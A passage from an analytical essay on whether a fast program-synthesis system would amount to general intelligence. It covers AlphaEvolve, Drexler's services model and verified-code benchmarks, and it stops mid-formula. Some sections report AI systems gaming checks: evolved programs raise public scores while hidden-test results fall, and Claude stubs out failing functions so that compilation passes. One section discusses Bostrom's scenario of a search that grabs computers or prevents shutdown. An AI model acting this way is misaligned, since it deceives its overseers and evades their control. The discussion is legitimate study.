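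People who answer no can use the same reply to support their own view. The routine would be compact and efficient, yet it would contain no concepts of nurses, music or prime numbers. It would write a rota and factor a number by the same manipulation of symbols. Everything specific to nursing would have to come from the check, which would have to be code. The amended premise 2 also accepts the judgement of the person who asked, but the routine could not use a ward manager's judgement until somebody had turned it into a program. Aaronson compares P equalling NP to a world in which anyone able to appreciate a great symphony could also compose one. He also notes that there may be no fast algorithm even for recognising great art. In that case composing it would not be an NP problem, and the routine would not help.

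Explanations present a similar difficulty. Aaronson cites Deutsch on the aim of science and regards a mathematical model of learning to explain as an important open problem. Until somebody solves it, nobody can write the check. If we gave the routine Chollet's first two points and asked for the shortest program that fits them, it could answer instantly and still get the third point wrong.

The routine alone would not be a general intelligence by the definition in premise 4, because people constantly solve problems that come without a check in code. It probably would be if a second system wrote good checks for those problems, but then the second system would be doing most of what we now call understanding a problem. So fast search isn't enough for general intelligence either, unless something else specifies what to search for.

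### What LeCun and Hassabis disagree about

People have no fast, general way to search. Aaronson sees excellent reasons to believe that human beings cannot solve NP-complete problems efficiently. They do well when they can spot a pattern. Anyone can see that 1,001 pigeons do not fit into 1,000 holes with one pigeon in each. Given the same problem, the standard programs for satisfying logical formulas, as Aaronson described them in 2011, would try one arrangement after another, practically forever.

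This raises the question of whether human intelligence is general at all. In a podcast interview in December 2025, Yann LeCun said that people think of themselves as general, "but it's simply an illusion". He gave the example of chess, which people play badly compared with machines because they lack the memory to explore many lines of play. In the dispute that followed, reported by The Decoder, Demis Hassabis replied that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". Hassabis found it more remarkable that people, whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering, had invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747.

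Part of the dispute concerns the no-free-lunch theorem, which implies that all search methods do equally well on average over every possible problem. Suppose each of three boxes may or may not contain a coin, and Alice opens boxes until she finds a coin. There are eight ways to fill the boxes. She finds a coin in the first box she opens in four of them, in the second box in two, and in the third in one. In the remaining case, all the boxes are empty. These numbers are the same whatever order she chooses. But if she knows that Bob always puts a coin in the left-hand box, she can start there and always find a coin on her first try.

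The theorem partly supports LeCun, because it shows that no learner can do better than others at everything. A learner that does well on some problems must make assumptions that hurt it on others. Hassabis accepts this but denies that it stops a system from being general. Chollet points out that the theorem weights all possible problems equally, whereas the problems we meet in our universe are a very special subset.

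We can see how special they are by counting. A yes-or-no question about 20 bits of input has $2^{20}$ possible inputs, about a million, so $2^{1{,}048{,}576}$ different functions could answer it. Fewer than $2^{8{,}001}$ programs have 8,000 bits or less. Almost none of these functions has a program as short as a kilobyte, and the only way to specify most of them is to write out something close to the full list of answers. The average in the theorem is therefore taken almost entirely over problems that nobody will ever have.

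Chollet takes a position between LeCun and Hassabis and compares intelligence to physical fitness. A fit person can run, swim and climb mountains, though human bodies evolved for a much narrower range of activities, but no amount of fitness would let anyone survive on Venus. Chollet finds the same breadth and limits in human thinking. People are very good at finding a short route through a few points on a map. When researchers ask for the *longest* route instead, people do worse than the simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining point. Chollet concludes that generality is a matter of degree and that we can measure it only over a stated range of tasks.

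Hassabis is right that a system can be specialized in this sense and still be general in the ordinary one. But his argument that a general system could in theory learn anything computable proves too little, because Levin's search can also find any program that we can check, given enough time and memory. Hassabis himself seems to want more than this. At Davos in January 2026, he defined artificial general intelligence as a system with *all* human cognitive abilities (Kahn, 2026, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*). The abilities he thought current systems lacked included learning from just a few examples, which is very close to what Chollet measures.

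A program-writer needs to be efficient only at writing the programs that people want. The no-free-lunch theorem rules out being efficient at writing every possible program. It can write the wanted programs efficiently only if its built-in assumptions or its experience suit them. If its assumptions and experience suit only spreadsheets and device drivers, it may write those faster than any human team but be no better than exhaustive search at writing anything else.

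## The case that a narrower tool would suffice

Some systems already write correct programs quickly within one small class but are useless outside it, and nobody considers them generally intelligent. People who think narrow synthesis tools could do most of the programming anyone wants usually cite these systems first, because they show that a machine can write correct programs without any broader ability.

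### Searching within a grammar

In syntax-guided synthesis, the customer supplies both a formula that the program must satisfy and a grammar that lists the pieces it may use. Rajeev Alur and colleagues gave the problem this name and a standard form in 2013. Suppose the customer wants a function $f$ that returns the larger of two whole numbers $x$ and $y$. The formula is

$$f(x,y) \ge x, \qquad f(x,y) \ge y, \qquad f(x,y) = x \ \text{ or } \ f(x,y) = y.$$

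Without the last condition, a function that always returned something far too large would pass. Let the grammar be

$$E \;\to\; x \;\mid\; y \;\mid\; \text{if } E \le E \text{ then } E \text{ else } E,$$

so an expression $E$ is either $x$, or $y$, or a conditional made of smaller expressions.

A common way to solve such problems is counterexample-guided synthesis, the same method that would run forever in Kim's tiny language. Armando Solar-Lezama and colleagues introduced it in 2006. A proposer finds the smallest expression that is right on all the examples so far, and a verifier looks for a new example on which it fails. Here the search takes three rounds:

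1. There are no examples yet, so the proposer tries $x$. The verifier finds the input (0, 1), for which $x$ gives 0 although the larger number is 1.
2. The proposer tries $y$, which is right on (0, 1). The verifier finds (1, 0), for which $y$ gives 0.
3. Neither variable gives 1 on both inputs, so the proposer goes on to conditionals. It tries "if $x \le y$ then $y$ else $x$", which is right on both, and the verifier finds no counterexample.

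The verifier can't test every pair of numbers, so it has to prove that no counterexample exists. If $x \le y$, the function returns $y$, which is at least as large as $x$. Otherwise it returns $x$, which is larger than $y$. Synthesis tools often use an SMT solver for such proofs, a program that determines whether a formula about numbers or other data can be true. Kant reported in 2018 that these solvers were fast enough for nontrivial problems, and that tools built on them had a clear advantage over neural networks in provable correctness.

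The small grammar makes this search easy. There are only 16 conditionals made of single variables, and the two that pass both examples are both correct. If the grammar had also allowed addition, $x + y$ would have passed both examples, and the verifier would have needed another counterexample, such as (1, 1), to reject it. Even without addition, the number of candidates grows quickly with nesting, from 18 expressions with at most one level of conditionals to 104,978 with at most two and about $10^{20}$ with at most three. Leaving out loops also helps, because every candidate finishes running. For formulas that only add and compare whole numbers, a verifier can always determine whether a candidate is correct.

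But the tool cannot write any program that the grammar leaves out. If the customer asked for the sum of $x$ and $y$, this search would never succeed, although adding one rule to the grammar would make the task trivial. Somebody has to choose a grammar that contains a solution and not too much else, which requires a rough idea of what the solution looks like.

### FlashFill

Millions of people have a tool of this kind on their computers. Microsoft added FlashFill, based on work by Sumit Gulwani, to Excel in 2013. Suppose a column contains "Ada Lovelace", "Alan Turing" and several hundred other names. The user types "Lovelace, A." next to the first one, and FlashFill writes "Turing, A." next to the second and fills in the rest of the column.

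FlashFill searches for a program that joins pieces of text. Each piece is either fixed, like the comma, or copied from the input between two positions, such as the start and end of a word. Many such programs fit a single example. One prints "Lovelace, A." whatever the input. Another copies the second word and another the last word, and these two give different results for "Mary Ann Evans". FlashFill therefore ranks the programs that fit, using its designers' knowledge of what spreadsheet users tend to want. If the result is wrong, the user can correct a cell, and the correction becomes a second example.

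FlashFill does this without any concept of a name. It could not fill a column with these people's birth years, because no way of cutting up "Ada Lovelace" produces 1815.

### Covering more programs

FlashFill comes close to satisfying the amended premise 2 within its class. Defenders of narrow tools could try widening the grammar to include all the remaining programs. But Hernandez, Saini and colleagues (2025) point out in *GP and LLMs for Program Synthesis* that a language able to express every computable function also makes the search space drastically larger. The tool then needs some way to find good candidates in it.

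Genetic programming is one way to write programs from examples. It starts with random programs, keeps those that do best on the examples, changes them at random and repeats. It needs no knowledge of human language or the world. Hernandez and colleagues compared PushGP, a genetic programming system, with OpenAI's language model GPT-4o on 25 tasks from coding websites and university homework. PushGP received only examples of inputs and outputs, while GPT-4o received examples, an English description of the task, or both.

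Each system ran 100 times on each task. A PushGP run could go through 1,200 generations of 1,000 programs, whereas GPT-4o had to answer immediately, without testing its program. A run succeeded only if the program was right on all its examples and on 2,000 new ones. The table shows how many of the 25 tasks each system solved at least once.

| System | With 200 examples | With 50 examples |
|---|---|---|
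| PushGP | 17 | 14 |
| GPT-4o, examples only | 15 | 14 |
| GPT-4o, description only | 13 | 13 |
| GPT-4o, examples and description | 18 | 18 |

With examples alone, PushGP, which evolves programs through random changes and selection, did about as well as GPT-4o, a model trained on an enormous amount of text and code. The two also solved different tasks. With 200 examples, PushGP and the version of GPT-4o that was given everything solved 23 of the 25 tasks between them.

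These counts leave out large differences in reliability. For example, one task is to reverse every word of five or more letters in a sentence. GPT-4o succeeded in all 100 attempts when given the description and in 52 when given only the 200 examples, while PushGP never succeeded. PushGP solved five tasks that GPT-4o never solved, but on four of them it succeeded so rarely that the difference could be due to chance.

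Hernandez and colleagues did not give the two systems equal computing power, and training GPT-4o took far more of it than any run of PushGP. But GPT-4o is a 2024 model and had no chance to correct its mistakes, so the results are weak evidence of how well current language models would do. They show that a search without any general knowledge can write many short programs if it has plenty of examples. But when the specification is a sentence, a system that can use it has a large advantage.

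### AlphaEvolve

Other systems put a language model inside the evolutionary search. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, presented Google DeepMind's version, which improves programs for scientific problems and computing infrastructure. It works roughly as follows:

1. A person supplies a description of the problem, a simple program to start from and a scorer, which is a program that grades every candidate.
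2. AlphaEvolve picks some of the better programs found so far and shows them to a language model, which proposes changes.
3. The scorer grades the new programs, and the best correct ones go back into the collection.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat. To avoid ending up with many copies of one idea, AlphaEvolve also keeps programs of different kinds.

Its best-known result is a method for multiplying two $4 \times 4$ tables of complex numbers. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes this as an improvement on a record that had stood for more than half a century. Volker Strassen's method of 1969, applied twice, needs 49 multiplications, and AlphaEvolve found a way to do it with 48. One can also use the method on larger tables by splitting them into 16 blocks, splitting the blocks in the same way, and so on. A table with 1,024 rows and columns goes through five rounds of splitting, so the saving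 is

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{48}{49}\right)^5 \approx 10\%.$$

Defenders of narrow tools can point out that the loop only raises one number and runs until somebody stops it. The result is an ordinary program that no longer needs a language model. People still have to define success, and *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that this took experts many months of effort.

Their opponents can reply that the language model was trained on a large part of what people have written about mathematics and programming, so its changes are much better than random ones. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* describes AlphaEvolve as combining ideas from a huge store of prior knowledge. This also explains how one loop can serve very different fields. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) uses it to speed up a method for computing with encrypted data. Adapting FlashFill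 to encryption would require a new grammar, but AlphaEvolve needs only new instructions, a new starting program and a new scorer.

Researchers can test which part matters more by changing one and keeping the other. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve that can use open-weight models, which anyone can download. The system matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on 5 of 9 problems, so the loop doesn't depend on Google's own models. But the open models also have broad training, so this result doesn't show that a narrow proposer would be enough.

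*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examines 121 recorded runs of four such systems on mathematical problems and programming contests. The four include EvoX, a 2026 successor that also adapts its search strategy during a run. The systems most often changed a program by adjusting its numbers. Changes to a program's overall design were rarer but more likely to raise its score. About 30% of the lines the systems added were ones they had deleted earlier in the same lineage.

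Pelleriti and colleagues then took 36 programs from the middle of runs and adjusted the numbers in them with Bayesian optimization, a standard statistical method. A language model picked out which numbers to adjust but did not adjust them. With only 24 trials per program, this improved 22 of the 36. They compared 15 of the adjusted programs with the best program from the whole run, and 13 were at least as good.

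In another experiment, they took 36 moments when a run had found a new best program and, for each, gave a language model the same prompt ten more times. The model almost never produced the same program, but the typical new program still got 76% of the original score. The model could therefore reproduce most of the success in one step, although the prompt already contained the programs the search had found by then.

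On the mathematical problems, a narrow method can do much of the work of the later rounds. But no experiment here replaced the language model as the source of new designs. Until one does, AlphaEvolve is better evidence that a narrow *procedure* can write remarkable programs than that a narrow *system* can.

### Drexler's services

The other way to cover all programs is to collect many narrow tools. Bostrom objected that there are too many tasks for programmers to write special-purpose software for each. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, agrees that people could not write all these tools by hand, but proposes automating their development.

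Drexler describes AI systems by the services they provide, such as translating a document or designing a spacecraft. For a system that works for clients, a new ability is a new service, so he regards general intelligence as an open-ended service that develops new services. He calls a world that has this service and everything it has developed *comprehensive AI services*.

Suppose the ward manager asks for a rota program. One service could interpret the request and ask about anything unclear, and another could suggest designs. Others could write the program, test it, predict whether the nurses would object to it and collect complaints for the next version. Each could be a separate system, and none has to be able to do everything. The services that develop services need developers too, but this regress is what Drexler calls "loopy, not infinite", because the developers can be other services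 of the same kind.

Part of his argument is that we use the word "intelligent" for both learning and competence. We call a child intelligent because she learns quickly, and an expert intelligent because of what he can already do. If a drug stopped the expert from forming new long-term memories, he could still solve difficult problems, and we would still call him intelligent. In people the two abilities normally come together, but AI developers routinely separate them. They can train a system on the pooled experience of a million cars and release a fixed version that learns nothing while it drives.

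AlphaEvolve is an example of this separation. According to *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026), AlphaEvolve's language models get no training on the problem. Everything new goes into the collection of programs, and the models stay exactly as they were before the run. A later system, TTT-Discover, does adjust the model itself to the problem.

Drexler's distinction also applies to the program-writer. The amended premise 2 requires only competence, so a program-writer that never changed after training could satisfy it.

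Drexler concludes that being able to develop AI systems for any purpose does not imply that any single system has general abilities. Research and development consists of many loosely connected tasks, such as designing chips and inventing training methods, and none requires competence at everything. He adds that improving a system for one task tends to make it worse at others, or unable to do them. A racing car can't carry a busload of passengers, and he expected an efficient translation program would never plan a route for a vehicle.

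That expectation looks weaker now. Developers train a single language model on a broad range of material, which then translates, writes code and plans journeys. This is often cheaper than building a separate system for each task. Drexler did allow for something similar, since he thought human-like learning might be essential for general learning ability. He suggested that developers could extract compact, specialized systems from a general one, though somebody would have to build the general system first.

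### What the services model concedes

Drexler's position gives only limited support to the case for narrow tools. He imagines a coordinated pool of AI resources that could do theoretical physics and biomedical research, design spacecraft, discuss its tasks with people and automate the development of its own successors. He writes that we would be inclined to call this "general, high-level AI". So if the program-writer is the whole pool, he accepts that it is generally intelligent and denies only that any individual part has to be.

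This is an important claim about engineering, but it does not refute premise 4. A person can play chess and comfort a friend even though no single brain cell can do either. The pool, like the program-writer together with the programs it runs, counts as general only if the ward manager does not have to coordinate the parts herself.

Some parts may also not be narrow. The service that interprets requests has to deal with clients as different as a ward manager and a shipping company, so it needs the broad knowledge that programmers acquire by asking customers good questions. Drexler replies that a system with broad knowledge can still have a narrow task. A translation service might know a great deal about history, chemistry and psychology, and use all of it only to translate. He is right that such a service need not do anything else. But if the service that interprets requests could explain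 a tax law, find the ambiguity in a nurse's request and learn the vocabulary of a new trade, many people would call it generally intelligent, even if its only job were to return a clear specification. The dispute is then mostly about whether "narrow" describes what a system knows or the task it performs.

### Whether a strong search is an agent

Bostrom raised a different objection to narrow tools in his discussion of tool AI. He argued that if we give a tool a goal and its search for a solution is powerful enough, the tool may behave much like an agent pursuing that goal.

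Bostrom describes two ways this could go wrong. The first is that the search might find a solution that meets the criterion in a way nobody intended. One of his examples is a real evolutionary search for an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The search produced a circuit that worked as a radio receiver and satisfied the test by picking up and amplifying signals from nearby computers.

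The other problem could arise before the search finds anything. A sophisticated program would plan its search, including what data to collect and how to use its computing power. It might then find that the plan most likely to succeed begins with getting more computers, or with preventing people from switching it off. An exhaustive search doesn't plan, because it just tries the next candidate, but the faster methods that the amended premise 2 requires could include this kind of planning.

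Drexler answers that intelligence can serve limited goals as well as unlimited ones. He takes this from Bostrom's own orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. Suppose Alice wants a rota program by Friday and allows the system one computer for one hour. Nothing that happens after Friday, or outside the hospital, makes the result better by her standard. If her standard also penalizes the use of computing power, an extra computer makes the result worse. Stronger optimization then pushes the system to use less computing power and to do nothing besides the task. The task of improving such a system can also have a deadline and a resource limit, and so can the task of improving the system that improves it.

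He also thinks that calling a system a rational agent tells us very little about it. Under the standard theory of rational choice, an agent is rational if its choices are consistent enough to fit some scale of preferences. A system that acts only once, or never, can't make inconsistent choices, so it counts as rational, but it need not make long-term plans or protect itself.

This is a good reply to the worry about seizing computers if the limits are part of what the system optimizes. It is a weaker reply to the worry about unintended solutions. Building an oscillator is a small task with a clear end, and the search still used the neighbours' computers. Pelleriti and colleagues found a milder version of the same problem. In the programming contests, the evolving programs received a public score during the search, and the researchers later graded them on hidden tests. On one problem, a system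 raised its public score while its result on the hidden tests fell by 1,610 rating points. This was overfitting and involved no scheming, but a stronger search would have more ways to raise the score without doing what people wanted.

Drexler suggests giving the system a model of what people approve of, trained on large amounts of text, and penalising unwanted side effects. The model would have to recognise the unwanted effects of a solution nobody had thought of. He calls the unintended emergence of agent-like behaviour a real concern, expects harmful interactions between services to be routine, and doesn't claim that his approach removes the danger.

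Whether the program-writer is an agent is a separate question from whether it is generally intelligent. A chess program that plays strangers online pursues a goal and responds to its opponents' moves, but it can only play chess. Drexler's pool of services could answer questions about any field, yet do nothing between requests. The amended premise 2 doesn't establish which of these a program-writer resembles more. So showing that it only works on request does not show that it is narrow, unless general intelligence is defined to require autonomy, as it is in OpenAI's definition.

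A tool that can write any program can also write agents, because agents that run on computers are programs. If Alice asks for software that keeps the wards fully staffed from now on, a program-writer that never acts on its own may still give her an agent. Drexler accepts that AI services could build powerful general agents, but he does not think anyone needs such agents to build the services.

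## How much of the work the specification does

Whoever asks for a program does some of the thinking before the program-writer starts. A ward manager who writes out every rule for the rota leaves the program-writer much less to work out than one who asks for "a fair rota". If the people who write specifications have already done the hard thinking, they would be supplying the general intelligence, and a narrow tool could turn their specifications into programs.

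### Where the information in a program comes from

Kolmogorov complexity, the length $K(x)$ of the shortest program that prints $x$, sets a limit on what a program-writer can add. Suppose that a program-writer $w$ always gives the same output for the same input, and that it turns the specification $s$ into the program $p$. Then

$$K(p) \le K(s) + K(w) + c,$$

where $c$ is a constant that does not depend on $s$, $w$ or $p$. The proof is short:

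1. Take the shortest program that prints $s$ and the shortest program that prints $w$.
2. Add some fixed instructions, of length $c$, that run both programs, then run $w$ on $s$ and print the result.
3. The combination prints $p$, so the shortest program that prints $p$ can't be longer than the combination.

(As in Levin's search, no program may be the beginning of another. Otherwise the computer could not tell where one ends and the next starts.)

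All the information in the finished program comes from the specification or was in the program-writer from the start, except for the results of any random choices the program-writer makes. If it asks the customer questions or looks up regulations, we have to count what it learns as part of the specification.

The inequality doesn't measure computation. The first billion digits of $\pi$ fill a large file, but a short program can print them, so the file contains very little information in this sense. A program-writer can therefore contribute computation as well as the built-in knowledge that the inequality measures.

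Computation is enough to turn a specification of sorting into a program. The formula from the beginning of the argument is a couple of lines long, and a search through all programs and proofs, like Kaiser's, is also a short program. Together they determine a correct sorting program, so however ingenious that program looks, it contains no more information than the formula and the search program.

Now suppose the customer types "Write a payroll program for Norway". At 8 bits a character, that is 272 bits. The finished program has to contain tax rates, thresholds, holiday pay and pension contributions. If the shortest statement of these rules takes 500,000 bits, the program-writer has to supply at least 499,728 of them, less the constant. No computation can derive the rules from the request, because a parliament could have chosen different ones. *No Silver Bullet* (Brooks, 1986), an essay on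 why software is hard to build, calls this complexity arbitrary, because programmers have to conform to whatever various people and institutions decided, whereas physicists can hope to find simple principles behind complicated facts.

A system can have this much knowledge without being intelligent. The 500,000 bits would fit in a 63-kilobyte file of tax rules, which a narrow payroll generator could read. The argument for general intelligence is stronger when requests come from every trade.

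The information argument partly supports the claim by Thórisson and colleagues that a specification already contains everything the resulting system will do. The claim is true of the sorting formula, if we ignore the effort of finding the program, but false of the request for a payroll program.

### Whether a detailed specification is already code

Programmers often say that a specification detailed enough to produce a program is itself code. If so, writing the specification is already programming, and the program-writer does little more than translate it. Gabriella Gonzalez defends this view in *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (2026), a post on the blog Haskell for all. Her main example is Symphony, an OpenAI project for managing coding agents. OpenAI published a specification for Symphony and suggested that people have an agent build it in a language of their choice.

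Gonzalez points out that much of this specification reads like code. It lists the fields of a database, for example, and gives the delay before Symphony retries a failed task, in milliseconds, as

$$\min(10{,}000 \times 2^{\text{attempt}-1},\ \text{maximum}).$$

With the default maximum of five minutes, the delays are 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 seconds, and then five minutes each time. A programmer could copy this line almost unchanged into a program.

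The specification still wasn't enough when Gonzalez asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to build Symphony in the language Haskell. The result had several bugs. Even when it ran without error messages, it made no progress on a test request to create an empty code repository. She adds that most programs for reading YAML, a common format for settings files, do not fully conform to its specification, even though the specification is extremely detailed and comes with tests.

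One failed attempt in early 2026 is weak evidence of what later systems can do. The Symphony specification also counts somewhat against her thesis. It is only a sixth as long as OpenAI's own version of the program, so any system that built Symphony correctly from it would have had to supply many of the details itself.

*A sufficiently comprehensive spec is not (necessarily) code* more usefully describes a specification as a set of possible programs, of which a piece of code is one member. For example, "a tool to convert miles to kilometres" allows a phone app or a website, and a conversion factor of 1.6 or 1.609. Adding "a textbox on a website" makes the set smaller. The specification is sufficient when the customer would be content with any reasonable program left in the set, even if many details remain open.

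Suppose a request leaves ten yes-or-no decisions open and the customer cares about three of them. The program-writer can settle the other seven either way, but unless it knows something about the customer, it has a one-in-eight chance of guessing all three that matter correctly.

Sorting is a clear counterexample to the slogan that a detailed specification is code. The formula determines the right output for every list but gives no method for producing it. The slow search through rearrangements and merging sorted halves both satisfy the formula, and merging never needs more than 69 comparisons for 20 different numbers. The customer can exclude the slow program without knowing how to write the fast one, by requiring that sorting $n$ numbers take at most $n\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ comparisons, which is 100 for 20 numbers. Sorting routines in widely used software often run to hundreds of lines,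 but the specification still fits in three.

Brooks already regarded sorting as an exception. He cited the software engineer David Parnas, who argued that in most cases people have to specify the solution method rather than the problem. Brooks agreed, but noted that programs for generating sorting routines worked well. Sorting problems can be described by a few parameters, and there are many known methods for solving them and explicit rules for choosing among those methods. He found it hard even to imagine how this approach could extend to ordinary software.

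A payroll program fits the slogan much better. Its tax rules are arbitrary, so a complete specification has to list them all, which leaves little to invent. Leslie Lamport, who created the specification language TLA+, compares specifications to architects' plans in *Who Builds a House without Drawing Blueprints?*. The comparison fits payroll well, because plans settle most of what the builders need to know, though the house still has to be built.

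### Writing code from a complete specification

Benchmarks of verified code generation can be used to compare writing specifications with writing code. The language model works in a programming language such as Lean, which can also check a proof that a program meets a formal specification. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 189 small tasks. A model had to write the program from an English description in one exercise, and the formal specification from an English description in another. In a third, it received both the program and the specification and had to prove that the program met the specification.

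One task is to remove the element at position $k$ from a list. The specification requires $k$ to be a valid position, the result to be one element shorter, the earlier elements to stay the same and the later ones to move up one place. The program is a single call to a built-in function, so the specification is longer than the code. This is not typical, since the median program has nine lines and the median specification has four. The longest specification, however, has 62 lines, more than any of the programs.

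Ye and colleagues mark a model's specification by comparing the set of programs it allows, $\hat\phi$, with the set that a reference specification allows, $\phi$. The model's specification is *sound* if it allows only correct programs ($\hat\phi \subseteq \phi$) and *complete* if it allows all of them ($\phi \subseteq \hat\phi$). Suppose the list has five elements, in positions 0 to 4. A specification that requires $k < 4$ is unsound, because it accepts programs that can't remove the last element. One that allows $k$ to be 5 is incomplete, because it rejects correct programs for failing at a position that doesn't exist. No procedure can settle every such comparison, so the marking system tries to find a proof, falls back on tests and sometimes returns "unknown".

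OpenAI's o3 did best among the general-purpose models. Given one attempt at each, it wrote correct code for 72.6% of tasks, sound and complete specifications for 52.3%, and valid proofs for 4.9%. It got both the code and the specification right for 41.2%.

This does not establish that specifications are harder to write than programs. A program only had to pass a median of five tests, while a specification also had to reject wrong inputs and outputs in a median of another 12. A more informative finding is that models wrote better code when they also received the reference specification, but the reference code gave them little or no help with writing specifications and sometimes made those specifications worse. Ye and colleagues had written reference specifications that could not simply be run as programs, so a model had to understand a specification to benefit from it.

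Some of the original descriptions were too short and vague to determine a specification, so Ye and colleagues expanded them by hand, to a median of 110 words. This removed much of the ambiguity in advance and gave the model information that an ordinary customer might have left out.

*CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter test with 161 problems. A model has to write a specification that matches a hidden one, and then a program with a proof that it meets the hidden specification. None of the methods they tried did well. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) reports results for the correctness proofs alone, using programs that GPT-5.2 had written and people had checked. A later system called Goedel-Code-Prover completed 54.0% of these proofs, and the best general reasoning model completed 23.6%.

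That result favours narrow tools, at least for the step that needs the least knowledge of the world. But *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* also reports a comparison that favours general systems, in which agents based on Claude Code did best, far ahead of specialized models that write a whole proof at once.

Most benchmarks of this kind supply the specification. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) collected 12,504 formal specifications and asked language models for programs with proofs. The models succeeded on 82% of the problems in the language Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Dafny and Verus pass much of the proof to an SMT solver, while a Lean proof usually needs more explicit steps. This may explain part of the difference, though the three sets of problems may also differ in difficulty.

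Adding an English description made no significant difference to these results. We would expect this from the information argument if the formulas are complete, because the description then adds nothing about what the program must do. The models could still fail to find a program or a proof, but that would be a failure of computation or technique. Bursuc and colleagues found that models' success at writing only the proofs in Dafny had risen from 68% to 96% in a year, so o3's 4.9% in Lean is probably a poor guide to current systems.

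### Requests that leave out what the tests require

SWE-bench tests models on less tidy requests, the real bug reports and feature requests posted to open-source projects. The model receives the text of a request and the code from before the developers changed it. Its change must then pass hidden tests taken from the developers' change. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review these problems and kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified.

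*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's audit of 138 of the 500 problems in the benchmark, all of them problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138, or about 16% of the whole benchmark. The audit did not cover the problems that o3 usually solved, and the proportion with flaws could be lower among those.

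In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests require details of one particular solution. For example, one request is for a tool that draws diagrams of Python code to use type hints, which are notes on what kind of value a variable holds. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but that name isn't in the request, so a working solution that used a different name would fail.

In another 18.8%, the tests cover behaviour that the problem description omits. In one case, the developers of a mathematics library had fixed three faults at once, but the description mentions only one. Models often fixed that one correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

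The newsletter Computer Things suggests that a test serves as a specification only if it changes exactly when the requirements change. A test that breaks when somebody renames an internal function doesn't qualify.

The information argument implies that a model can reliably satisfy a requirement missing from both the request and the code only if it already contains that requirement. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that should have been almost impossible. In one, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter in the web framework Django, although the request did not explicitly ask for it. The model's written reasoning included the fact that Django had added this parameter around the version in question. The model seems to have supplied the missing part of the specification from memory rather than by working out what the customer wanted.

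OpenAI recommended switching to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reviews the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 as suspicious, and coding agents under human supervision then judged 200 of those to be broken (27.4% of the public tasks). In a separate review, software engineers, five per task, counted 249 broken tasks (34.1%). Some tests were too strict, and others were so weak that incomplete solutions could pass. Some requests left out necessary details or were misleading.

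The best models' scores on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model that fails only 19.7% of the tasks must have passed broken ones that make up at least 7.7% of the benchmark by the agents' count, or 14.4% by the engineers'. Weak tests, lucky guesses or memory could explain those passes. A high score on such tasks is poor evidence of understanding, and a failure may mean only that the model chose the wrong name for a function.

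OpenAI has an interest in blaming the tests for its models' failures, but the individual examples are convincing. OpenAI also points out that the developers wrote these requests to collaborate, often through long discussions. The original programmers could ask what somebody meant. The model gets one message from the discussion and is tested on the final result.

### An old program as the specification

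The specification can also be an existing program. Bun is a set of tools for building, testing and running JavaScript programs. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, had written it in the language Zig, and in May 2026 he used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to translate it into Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that the original had 535,496 lines of code, excluding comments. Sumner wanted to keep Bun's behaviour and design but have Rust's compiler catch many of the memory-handling mistakes that kept causing crashes.

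The old program settled what the new one should do. Bun's tests also worked for both versions, because they were written in neither Zig nor Rust. They make over a million separate checks. The work went roughly as follows:

1. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express common patterns from the Zig code in Rust, and Claude recorded the results in a guide.
2. Claude went through the code to work out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. Rust programs state some of this explicitly, but the Zig code had left it implicit.
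3. After a trial with three files, Claude translated all 1,448. For each file, one copy of Claude wrote the Rust code and two others looked for mistakes.
4. Other copies fixed about 16,000 errors that the compiler had found, and then worked on the failing tests until all of them passed.

This took 11 days, used up to 64 copies of Claude at once, and cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's usual prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and employs him, so he has a reason to present the project favourably.

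Even with such a detailed specification, some instructions were ambiguous. When Sumner asked Claude to make all the parts compile, it put empty functions in place of those that caused errors. That met the request literally, and he had to change the instructions to stop Claude from doing it.

The finished version also introduced 19 known faults, which the team later fixed. One arose from a line of code that looks nearly the same in both languages. Zig's `assert`, which checks that a condition holds, evaluates the condition in every version of the program, but the Rust command that Claude used disappears from the version released to users. Evaluating this condition also updated some data, so the released program stopped updating them. The Zig code had specified the right behaviour, but Claude mistranslated it and the tests didn't reveal the mistake.

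Sumner wanted the port to look as though a mechanical translator had produced it, so a narrow tool could conceivably do the job, given enough knowledge of both languages and a way to trace how a program uses memory. A general-purpose model did the work, however, so the port does not show that a narrow tool would have succeeded. But it shows how much is possible once people have decided, over five years, what a program should do.

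### Deciding what to build

Brooks distinguishes two sources of difficulty in software. *Essential* difficulty lies in the ideas that make up a program, including its data, its algorithms and how they fit together. *Accidental* difficulty comes from expressing those ideas in a programming language and making the program run on a machine. (The terms are Aristotle's, and "accidental" does not mean "by chance".) Porting Bun involved much accidental difficulty, because Sumner kept the old design. Willison (2026) quotes the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto, who concluded from the port that Bun could now move to almost any language in a week or two.

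If a fraction $a$ of the work is accidental and a tool reduces the time for it to nothing, the whole job becomes

$$\frac{1}{1-a}$$

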